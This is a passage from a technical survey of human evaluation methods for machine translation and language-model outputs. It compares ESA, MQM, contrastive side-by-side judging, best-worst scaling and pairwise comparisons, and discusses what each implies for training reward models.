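Kocmi and colleagues tested this on 12 English–German systems and a human translation from WMT 2023. They ran ESA twice with different annotators, ran MQM again with professionals who already knew it, and compared everything with WMT's own MQM data. ESA and the new MQM run each put 74 of the 78 system pairs (94.9%) in the same order as WMT's MQM. Direct assessment did clearly worse. ESA was also faster and cheaper than MQM. Scores computed from the ESA marks by formula ranked systems less accurately than the scores annotators gave directly,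 which supports asking annotators for a score.

The same experiment shows that absolute scores can depend heavily on who gives them. WMT's MQM annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, with an average penalty of 7.1 points, while the new MQM annotators marked 0.53 on the same translations, with an average penalty of 1.2. Yet both groups followed an MQM protocol and put the systems in nearly the same order. ESA's two groups differed less, but the second marked more than twice as many errors as the first (1.00 against 0.45 per segment) and still gave a slightly higher average score (84.5 against 81.8). Training a reward model on a mixture of the two MQM datasets would teach it which group had marked each translation.

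WMT adopted ESA for its main evaluation in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). It used ESA again in 2025, with MQM for two language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

### Two translations on one screen

MQM and ESA still showed annotators one translation at a time, so an annotator could treat the same mistake inconsistently. They might mark "lawyer" as an error in translation B and then, an hour later, leave it unmarked in translation A. Only B would lose points for a mistake that both translations contain.

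Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured how often this happens. They compared three protocols on news texts from WMT 2023:

- ordinary MQM, with one translation shown;
- side-by-side MQM, in which annotators see two translations and mark the errors in both;
- side-by-side ranking, in which annotators see two translations and choose one as better or much better, or call them about the same.

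The researchers chose five pairs of systems of similar quality for each language pair, since such systems are the hardest to tell apart. The same three professional translators judged each translation under all three protocols. To compare agreement across protocols, the researchers converted each annotator's MQM scores into a preference for one translation, the other or neither. They excluded one Chinese–English annotator as an outlier.

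| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Ranking, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Agreement improved, but only one gain was large, and all six alphas are far below the conventional threshold of 0.67. Simply ranking the two translations barely improved agreement for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that weighing accuracy against style in one's head is harder than marking errors first.

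Showing translations side by side had a much bigger effect on how annotators marked shared errors. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, annotators marked the same span in both 27% of the time with ordinary MQM and 67.5% of the time side by side. In English–German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%.

However, consistency also rose between systems that annotators had *not* seen together, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German. Song and colleagues think that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' standards in general. The annotators may instead have improved through another year of practice, since the same people made the ordinary MQM annotations in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024. Roughly half of the improvement could have come from something other than seeing both translations together.

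The ties matter because annotators should be able to rate two equally good translations as equal. Ordinary MQM rarely produces ties, since one inconsistently marked error is enough to give the translations different scores. But a higher tie rate isn't always better. In English–German, ONLINE-A was significantly better than ONLINE-Y under both kinds of MQM. In the ranking task, annotators called 37% of the pairs from these two systems ties, and ONLINE-Y came out slightly ahead, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A choice between "better" and "about the same" may have been too coarse to capture a small but real difference. Ranking costs about a third less than MQM, which makes it a reasonable option when missing such differences is acceptable.

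Seeing a second translation also helped annotators find errors they had overlooked. In Chinese–English, they marked more major accuracy errors with side-by-side MQM. Some of these had been marked before under a different category, but when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found many that had not been marked at all. A missing or altered detail is hard to notice in a fluent sentence unless another translation includes it.

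### What the judge sees and what the judge answers

Side-by-side MQM doesn't fit the usual choice between rating and ranking. The annotator compares two translations, but never says which is better. Each translation gets its own list of errors and its own score. What appears on the screen and what the annotator has to answer are separate decisions:

| | Absolute answer | Relative answer |
|---|---|---|
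| One output shown | Direct assessment, MQM, ESA | – |
| Several outputs shown | Side-by-side MQM, contrastive ESA | WMT's ranking of five, side-by-side ranking |

The scores in the lower-left cell may not be truly absolute, because a translation's score could depend on the translation shown beside it. In Song and colleagues' study, annotators judged a GPT-4 system twice in side-by-side MQM, once beside another machine system and once beside a human translation. Its standardized scores were nearly the same, at −0.29 and −0.31, but this is limited evidence because it comes from only one system.

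### Contrastive ESA

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with more outputs. In contrastive ESA (cESA), annotators see several translations of the same document in parallel columns, mark major and minor errors in all of them, and score each translation from 0 to 100.

They also changed the scale so that scores move in steps of 5 and each range has a description. A score from 45 to 60, for instance, means that the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision. Graham and colleagues had deliberately avoided such labels, but the annotators preferred them.

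To separate the effect of the new scale from that of the new layout, the researchers first compared ordinary ESA with cESA showing a single translation. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points with ESA to 13.4 with cESA. Annotators using cESA marked more errors, 3.5 per segment instead of 2.8, and took longer, 167 seconds instead of 151. The researchers also report that cESA gave a more stable ranking, but their table lists 0.964 for ESA and 0.962 for cESA.

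The main experiment used 38 English documents from WMT 2025, divided into 97 segments. Each document had ten Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a human. The researchers added two duplicates to check whether annotators scored the same translation consistently. That made twelve outputs per document, which could be divided evenly into screens of one, two, three or four. Each annotator was a professional translator who judged all twelve versions of a document in the same layout and could go back and change earlier scores.

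| Outputs shown | Seconds per segment | Difference between annotators | Difference from own earlier score | Stability of ranking | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Both differences are mean absolute errors in points. Stability measures how well a ranking based on part of the data matches the ranking based on all of it, where 1 is a perfect match.

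Showing three outputs at a time looks best. Time per segment fell by 31%, annotators differed from each other by three points less, and the ranking was slightly more stable. Annotators saved some of that time by reading the source once for three translations. With two outputs, the ranking was less stable than with one, and annotators differed from their own earlier scores by 14.1 points instead of 9.7. They were also slightly less consistent with themselves when shown three, although that difference is within the margin of error.

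Self-consistency was highest with four outputs per screen, but that test may have been easier, because it is easy to give two identical outputs the same score when they appear side by side. If the outputs were assigned to screens at random, an output and its duplicate would share a screen 27% of the time with four outputs per screen, and never with one.

The headline result is also harder to interpret because annotators marked fewer errors when they saw several outputs, and the time per *error* fell by only 13% with three shown. They may have stopped marking things that weren't errors, or worked less thoroughly.

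Annotators also gave all ten translations higher average scores when shown two, three or four outputs than when shown one. The mean over all ten rose from 72.9 with one output to 76.9 with three. The gap between the best and worst translations shrank from 22.4 to 18.7 points, by about the same proportion as the disagreement between annotators. Since mean absolute error doesn't correct for chance, some of its improvement from 20.0 to 17.0 may only reflect this narrower use of the scale. This objection doesn't apply to the gain in stability, but that gain is small.

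The research team also tested whether neighboring outputs distorted a translation's score. The translation's position on the screen and its similarity to the others made very little difference. The quality of its neighbors had a small effect. A translation lost about half a point on average when it appeared beside a stronger one, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1.4 points depending on the layout and on how the researchers measured the neighbors' quality.

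Half a point is much less than the 17 points that separate two annotators, but it could still matter between close competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the system Algharb were only 0.6 points apart with three outputs shown. Random assignment protects the ranking fairly well because each system gets a similar mix of neighbors, but it doesn't correct the individual scores that a reward model learns from.

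Outputs on the same screen also received more similar scores than outputs on different screens. When three were shown together, scores differed by an average of 12.9 points within a screen and 17.8 between screens. Zouhar and colleagues interpret this as better calibration. If random assignment made the outputs equally varied on every screen, the larger gap between screens would come from annotators changing their standards from one screen to the next, which doesn't affect comparisons within a screen. But annotators may also have made scores on the same screen too similar, and there are no true scores to check against.

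This suggests two ways to use the scores for a reward model. Three scores from one screen can serve as ratings. They also give three pairwise comparisons, with the difference between two scores as the size of the preference, all from one person who saw the three outputs together.

### WMT in 2026

WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the year's largest changes. The organizers also planned to have people judge every submitted system except broken ones, rather than drop weak entrants using automatic metrics as they had before. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) page lists their results paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

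"Dynamic" means that weaker systems get fewer and fewer judgments as the evaluation goes on. Several of the organizers worked out the reasoning in Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. After a warm-up in which annotators judge every system on the same items, the program picks the next system to judge with a probability that depends on its current rank. One of the rules they studied makes the probability proportional to

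$$\frac{1}{\text{rank}}$$

With ten systems, the top system would get about 34% of the new judgments and the last system about 3%, instead of 10% each. They proved that this rule is optimal if mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most, in a specific sense, and all systems' scores are equally variable. They acknowledge that the second condition fails in practice.

When texts are sampled unevenly, some systems may again be judged on harder texts than others. The proposed remedy is to estimate a quality for each system and a difficulty for each text, add the two to predict the missing scores, and then average every system over the same texts. This assumes that a hard text lowers every system's score by the same amount, as Graham and colleagues assumed when they compared 2007 with 2012.

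Dynamic sampling could also skew scores in the contrastive layout. As weak systems are shown less often, strong systems appear beside each other more, so the half-point penalty for having a strong neighbor no longer affects all systems equally. WMT had a similar problem when it used rankings, because a system's win rate depended on its opponents. The effect should be much milder now, since a strong neighbor lowers a translation's score by half a point instead of handing it a loss.

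In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) counted 102,060 judged items, 561,481 marked error spans, 48 systems and 383 annotators in the released data. Human translation from scratch came first in the 16 language pairs they analyzed, although it was available for only some of those pairs. But the experts in the cESA experiment had put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the human translator in every layout, so a low rank for a human translation is no longer good evidence that the annotators are careless.

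With absolute scores, too, people disagreed about how to combine judgments. Kanojia and colleagues entered a system that chose among other models' translations. It ranked 13th of 44, with an average of 75.8, when every segment counted equally, and 20th, with 67.4, when every document did. Human post-editing of machine output rose from eighth to second under the same change. The rankings shifted because annotators scored each spoken document as a single segment, while a software document could contain up to 37, so speech made up 20% of the Kanojia system's segments but 66% of its documents.

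WMT also tested automatic metrics against the contrastive scores. For individual segments, the official test used differences between outputs on the same screen, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on a family of translation models. The organizers therefore used the annotators' absolute scores as comparisons.

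## How consistent are people, and do their ratings and rankings agree?

Developers often justify collecting comparisons by saying that people find it easier to compare two outputs than to score one, and do it more reliably. Hardly anyone has measured whether comparing is easier. Experiments give some support to the claim that it is more reliable, though less than their headline figures suggest.

### The law of comparative judgment

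The theory goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Each time someone looks at a specimen, they get some impression of its excellence, and that impression varies from one look to the next. When they compare two specimens, they pick the one that seems better at that moment. If the impressions of A and B follow normal distributions with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and correlation $\rho$, then

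$$P(B \succ A) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry formula is very similar, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

The correlation is one reason to expect comparisons to be more reliable. Suppose a person's impression of B is on average 10 points higher than their impression of A, and both impressions have a standard deviation of 10. If they judge A and B on different days, the impressions are uncorrelated and B comes out ahead 76% of the time. If they judge both together, their strictness that day affects both impressions. If this makes the correlation 0.5, B comes out ahead 84% of the time. But the correlation could also be negative, if a chance good impression of one output makes the other look worse. At −0.5, B comes out ahead 72% of the time.

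The law explains how to build a scale from comparisons, but only experiments can show whether people compare more reliably than they rate. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone valued the law because it allows checks of internal consistency even though its unit is "frankly subjective". If we know how often B beats A and how often C beats B, we can predict how often C should beat A and test that prediction against people's actual choices.

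"Reliable" can mean that a judge gives the same answer twice or that different judges give the same answer, and improving one doesn't always improve the other. In the contrastive ESA experiment, showing annotators two translations instead of one brought their scores slightly closer to each other's but further from their own earlier scores. Ease is separate from both kinds of reliability, since a task may feel easy because the judge has settled on something superficial, such as length.

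Translation studies don't show a clear advantage for comparisons. The students in the study by Kreutzer and colleagues were about equally consistent with ratings and preferences. In the study by Song and colleagues, simply ranking two translations barely improved agreement. The best evidence for comparisons comes from research outside translation.

### Picking the best and worst of four

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had online workers judge how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases are. In one task, workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, called best-worst scaling, they saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative.

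*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that choosing the best and worst of four items settles five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. A term's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

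Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected about 64,000 annotations with best-worst scaling and about 64,000 with ratings. They randomly split each set in half and correlated the scores from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for difficult terms. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

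Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to match the ratings' 0.95. However, each of its annotations involves reading four terms and giving two answers. The work per term looks like this:

| To reach a correlation of 0.95 | Ratings | Best-worst scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 10 | 3 |
| Answers given | 10 | 6 |
| Times someone reads the term | 10 | 12 |

Best-worst scaling saves effort when the items are single words, which take almost no time to read. That saving could disappear with long chatbot answers, because reading them may be most of the work.

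The researchers also had the same workers rate 180 terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer gaps. They report no equivalent test for best-worst scaling, so we can't conclude from this experiment whether people are more consistent with themselves when comparing terms than when rating them.

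They also did not measure mental effort. They point out that a rating involves hidden comparisons, since someone who rates the word "good" has to score it no lower than "okay" and no higher than "great". A best-worst question makes the comparisons explicit, but the worker has to consider four terms at once.

### Asking one question at a time

*RankME* (2018) tested comparisons on whole sentences. The researchers took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into text, and had three online workers judge each output in three ways:

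- a rating on a six-point scale;
- magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed score and workers give an output twice that score if it seems twice as good;
- RankME, which combines magnitude estimation with a relative ranking of all the systems' outputs.

Workers judged naturalness, informativeness (whether the text included all the useful information) and overall quality. Some answered all three questions together, and others answered one question per task. The figures below are intra-class correlations, a measure of agreement between raters on which 1 is perfect:

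| Question | How asked | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Together | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness | Separately | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | Together | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Overall quality | Separately | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | Together | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Informativeness | Separately | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

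RankME produced the highest agreement whenever workers answered the questions separately. Part of its advantage came from the scale, because plain magnitude estimation also produced higher agreement than the six-point scale. Adding the relative ranking raised agreement by a further 0.15 for naturalness, 0.08 for quality and 0.03 for informativeness.

Separating the questions mattered more, raising agreement on overall quality from 0.10 to 0.68 with RankME and from 0.02 to 0.41 with the ordinary scale. However, the highest figure in the table was for informativeness on the ordinary scale, when workers answered all three questions together. Checking whether a sentence contains the required facts may be concrete enough that raters don't need a comparison.

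### Do ratings and rankings pick the same winner?

Ratings and rankings could each be reliable and still disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*, using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Judges rated single responses from 1 to 7, and separately compared pairs of responses, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings to rankings, so a response rated 5 beat one rated 4, and equal ratings counted as a tie.

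They compared the results for 500 pairs judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Adding up the cells of their tables gives:

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie under one protocol, winner under the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The researchers report that ratings and rankings disagreed roughly 60% of the time, but in most of those cases one method produced a winner and the other a tie, which is less serious than picking opposite winners. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most responses a 5 or 6, so its ratings tied in 57% of pairs. For the rankings, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed.

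Ratings and rankings agree poorly even after allowing for ties. When both protocols produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time for people and 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same tables, is about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

It is less clear how much of the human disagreement comes from the protocols. Thirteen people did the ratings and a different thirteen did the rankings, so some of it is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among the rankers by comparing one person's choice with the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. With the same half credit, the human ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time.

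Changing the protocol altered the result about as much as changing the person did. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second pools three people's judgments on both sides, which should make it higher. The protocol may therefore have a real effect, but a smaller one than "60% disagreement" suggests. Differences between people can't explain the disagreement between GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and rankings, since one model gave both. Ratings and rankings from the stronger GPT-4 also disagreed in 50% of pairs.

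Ratings and rankings disagreed more often when the two responses were similar in quality. The two responses' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both methods favored the same response, compared with 1.28 points when they favored different ones.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave higher ratings to denser responses but cared more about accuracy when comparing. In one of the paper's examples, the reverse happened. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, following a long list of rules. One response was a short question that broke some of the rules, and the other was a long story about two people peeling an orange, which broke more of them. The raters checked the rules and gave the short response a 4 and the story a 2. Two of the three rankers preferred the story, one of them because the short response was "kind of boring in comparison". A few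 such cases can't establish which features each protocol favors in general, but they show how two sensible judges can apply different standards.

### Each protocol favors its own model

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Human judges compared the selected responses with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

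When people judged by ranking, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with a reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with one trained on rankings. When people rated each response separately, the reward model trained on ratings improved the win rate by 5.0 points and the one trained on rankings by 4.3, a difference well within chance.

The pattern was clearer in a follow-up with a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large, and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. These are the win rates against DaVinci-003:

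| Judged by | Trained on ratings | Trained on ratings converted to preferences | Trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 47.7% | 46% | 42.0% |
| Rankings | 43.9% | 45% | 47.3% |

The ratings in the middle column went through the same training formula as the rankings. The resulting model still did better than the ranking-trained one when GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the responses, and worse when it ranked them. The difference therefore seems to come from the judgments, not from the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry. A developer who both trains and evaluates with rankings will tend to overestimate their advantage over ratings.

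### Why a second option changes the answer

Psychologists know a similar effect from studies of how people value things. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a second-hand music dictionary, and to say how much they would pay:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
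| Average price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

Students who saw only one dictionary couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but they knew that a torn cover was bad. Those who saw both could see that A had half as many entries as B. Hsee argues that when people see one option at a time, they give less weight to qualities that are hard to judge without a comparison.

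The $4 difference between the students who saw only A and those who saw only B could have been chance ($p = 0.1$), but the reversal between the two conditions was highly significant. A second experiment tested the explanation with two programmers applying for a job. One had better grades but had written only 10 programs in the required language, while the other had written 70. Students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than what the number of programs meant. As Hsee predicted, they offered more money to the candidate with better grades when they saw one candidate at a time, and more to the experienced candidate when they saw both, although the second difference was not significant.

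Every student answered with an amount of money, so the reversal came from what they saw, not from the type of answer. Bansal and colleagues found something similar with 1-to-7 ratings. In 58% of 500 pairs, rating the two responses side by side gave a different result from rating each one alone. They didn't repeat either procedure to check how often its results would change, so some of that 58% is probably noise.

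Completeness is probably hard to judge in a single output too, which would help explain why Song and colleagues' annotators noticed some errors only when they saw a second translation. The effect should be weaker for experienced annotators than for Hsee's students, because someone who has rated hundreds of outputs can compare a new one with those they remember. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues allow for evaluation that is partly joint and partly separate in this way.

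When people judge options separately, they sometimes value the clearly worse one more. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. But comparing can also exaggerate a difference that wouldn't matter to someone who saw only one output. Chatbot users usually see a single answer, so a response that wins because the other was "boring in comparison" may not please them more than the other would have.

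### Preferences that go in circles

Comparisons can also contradict each other, as in the cycles that Lopez found among WMT systems. A judge who compares each pair of three outputs once might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best when all three scores are equal, so a reward model trained on them learns that the outputs are equally good, even though the judge had a clear preference in each pair.

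*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two LLM judges for such cycles. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles occurred for 4.0% of instructions when the three models compared differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in both cases. Choosing each winner by a coin flip would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than chance by this measure. Both judges are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

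Much of the problem was position bias, a tendency to favor a response because it comes first or second. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order of the responses affected at least one of the three comparisons for over 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues showed each judge both orders and averaged the results, which reduced cycles for GPT-4-Turbo but not for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when order made no difference. A judge can do this without making any mistake, if quality has several dimensions:

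| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

A judge who always picks the response that is better on two of the three dimensions will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Changing the prompt helped little. A checklist slightly reduced cycles, but allowing ties increased them. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from prompting as limited and proposes cleaning the data used to train LLM judges instead.

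When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, the cycles among their 20 models disappeared, but the results still failed Thurstone's consistency check. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-4o 50% of the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. Such discrepancies were enough to change the rankings. When Xu and colleagues ranked the models by their win rates against a single opponent, and did this for 20 different opponents, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. As at WMT, the solution was to compare every model with many opponents and fit all the results together.

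### Ratings that move

Ratings can't form a cycle if each output has one fixed score, because the scores put all the outputs in order. Inconsistencies in ratings show up in the scores themselves.

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied the 2022 WMT evaluation, in which all the annotators for a language pair scored the same set of up to 100 segments on a 0-to-100 slider. One English–Japanese annotator never gave a score below 52. Another used only 13 different scores, mostly near marks on the slider, while others used more than 40. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave every segment a score between 83 and 87.

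Annotators often put the same segments in different orders, and standardizing their scores can't fix that. The median rank correlation between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech. But most annotators used the scale in much the same way in later sessions, so a set of shared segments can reveal each person's lasting scoring habits.

Scores also depended on what the annotator had just read. For quality control, the organizers had annotators score some documents a second time with several sentences deliberately damaged. Undamaged sentences scored almost the same as the first time if they came before any damage (0.26 points higher on average), but 1.9 points lower if they came after a damaged sentence. The typical change was still zero, and English–Japanese showed no such effect.

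The opposite happened in contrastive ESA, where translations scored slightly lower beside *stronger* ones. This may be because annotators treat the sentences of a document as one translator's work, so a serious error makes them suspicious of later sentences, whereas they judge parallel translations against each other.

Standardizing with shared segments, as Knowles had suggested, adds relatively little work if each person judges many segments afterward. The median English–Chinese annotator went on to judge 3,600 more segments, so another 100 would be a small addition, but the median English–Japanese annotator judged only 800. It is also unknown whether annotators adjust their standards when translation quality changes. If they do, their scores on a shared set at the start would become a worse guide to their strictness as the work went on.

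## How much can be learned from one rating or one comparison?

A simple statistical model shows what each kind of judgment is worth. Suppose that a rater's score is the output's true quality, plus the rater's severity, plus noise:

$$y_{ij} = q_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of output $i$, $s_j$ is how far rater $j$ tends to score above or below other raters, and $e_{ij}$ is an error that varies from one judgment to the next. Suppose output B is one unit better than output A, and $s_j$ and $e_{ij}$ are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit.

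If one rater scores both outputs, the rater's severity shifts both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. That difference averages 1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$, so B gets the higher score with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 76%. If a different rater scores each output, the two severities raise the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, and the probability falls to $\Phi(1/2)$, or 69%.

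A judge who forms the same two impressions but reports only which output seems better also picks B 76% of the time. The table also shows how many judgments it takes to be right 95% of the time, by averaging the scores or taking a majority vote:

| | Correct after one judgment of the pair | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One rater scores both | 76% | 6 raters, 12 scores |
| Different raters score each | 69% | 22 raters, 22 scores |
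| One judge compares them | 76% | 9 judges, 9 comparisons |

A comparison of two outputs by one rater tells us more than scores from two different raters, because it removes differences in how harshly raters score. Having the same rater score both outputs also removes those differences, and the two scores carry more information than a preference alone.

### The missing gap

A single comparison doesn't measure the size of the gap between two responses. The share of judges who prefer one response over the other gives only the ratio of the gap to the noise, so a gap of 3 with noise of 3 produces the same 76% as a gap of 1 with noise of 1.

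Even if the noise is known, it takes 1.9 times as many comparisons as pairs of scores from one rater to estimate a gap of 1 equally well. For a gap of 3, it takes 9.4 times as many, because judges then pick B 98% of the time and it takes a lot of data to measure how rare the exceptions are.

A comparison doesn't show how much better one response is than another, which matters when improving a model on one prompt means giving up an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can systematically find the model people would most prefer. In their example, the choice is between fixing a factual error on one prompt and improving the style on another. Comparisons within each prompt favor both changes but don't show which is worth more.

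Comparisons remove the effect of how severely each rater scores, but not of other differences between raters, such as carelessness. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) notes that the usual Bradley-Terry model does not account for these differences and proposes estimating each worker's reliability together with the rewards.

### Is comparing less noisy?

The calculation above assumed that people compare outputs by silently scoring each one. If they did, scores would be at least as informative as comparisons, because anyone can convert two scores into a comparison, and processing data can't add information about the truth (the data processing inequality). Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argued in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that the inequality doesn't apply here, because people may use a different process to compare than to score.

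They tested this on seven tasks with 100 online workers each, randomly assigning every worker to score items or compare pairs. They then converted each worker's scores into comparisons. These are the revised results from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
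|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

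The last two tasks had no correct answers, so "errors" there means disagreements between workers. Comparing was more accurate than scoring in six of the seven tasks, though often by only a few points. Differences in workers' severity can't explain this, because each converted comparison used two scores from the same worker. The advantage was smallest for spelling and reversed for taglines, the two tasks most like judging text.

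The theory in these papers asks how well the best possible method can estimate the quality of $d$ items from $n$ judgments in the worst case. A score is quality plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison shows which item is ahead after adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ to the difference in quality. There is no severity term. With judgments spread evenly, the average squared error per item is

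$$\text{scores: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: } C\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

The factor $C$ depends on how widely quality varies relative to the noise, but its bounds don't depend on $n$ or $d$. So once there is enough data, the choice between ratings and comparisons depends on their noise levels and the range of quality, and collecting more judgments won't reverse it.

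The theorem doesn't give a usable threshold. If quality ranges from −1 to 1 and the comparison noise is 1, the 2014 bounds only show that $C$ is between 0.00002 and 10,000. Shah and colleagues sensibly advise testing both rating and comparison on a small sample with known answers.

They also estimated quality from five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a lower squared error for pitch (0.444 against 0.508) and distance (0.168 against 0.330), while scores gave a slightly lower error for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). The distance result is puzzling, since workers who scored made only slightly more errors than those who compared. The 2014 paper reported a 46% error rate for the workers who scored, and the 2015 paper changed it to 20% but did not change the distance result.

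Which pairs people compare also matters. If judges compare each item only with the next one in a chain, the error grows much faster with the number of items than if they compare all pairs equally often. In theory, comparing every item with one fixed item is nearly as good as comparing all pairs, but Xu and colleagues' LLM judges ranked models differently depending on which opponent they used. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) relates the speed of learning to how well the comparisons connect the outputs and to the margins between the outputs.

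### Scores from raters nobody can calibrate

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that raters' scores can contain useful information beyond their order, even if nothing is known about how each rater uses the scale. In their basic case, two raters each score one of two outputs, assigned at random. Each rater's scores may distort quality in any way that still gives better outputs higher scores. Since neither rater sees both outputs, a method that uses only rankings must guess which output is better.

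Take the lenient rater who would give A and B 7 and 8 out of 10, and the harsh rater who would give them 4 and 5:

| Assignment | A's score | B's score | Gap | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater gets A, lenient rater gets B | 4 | 8 | 4 | B (right) |
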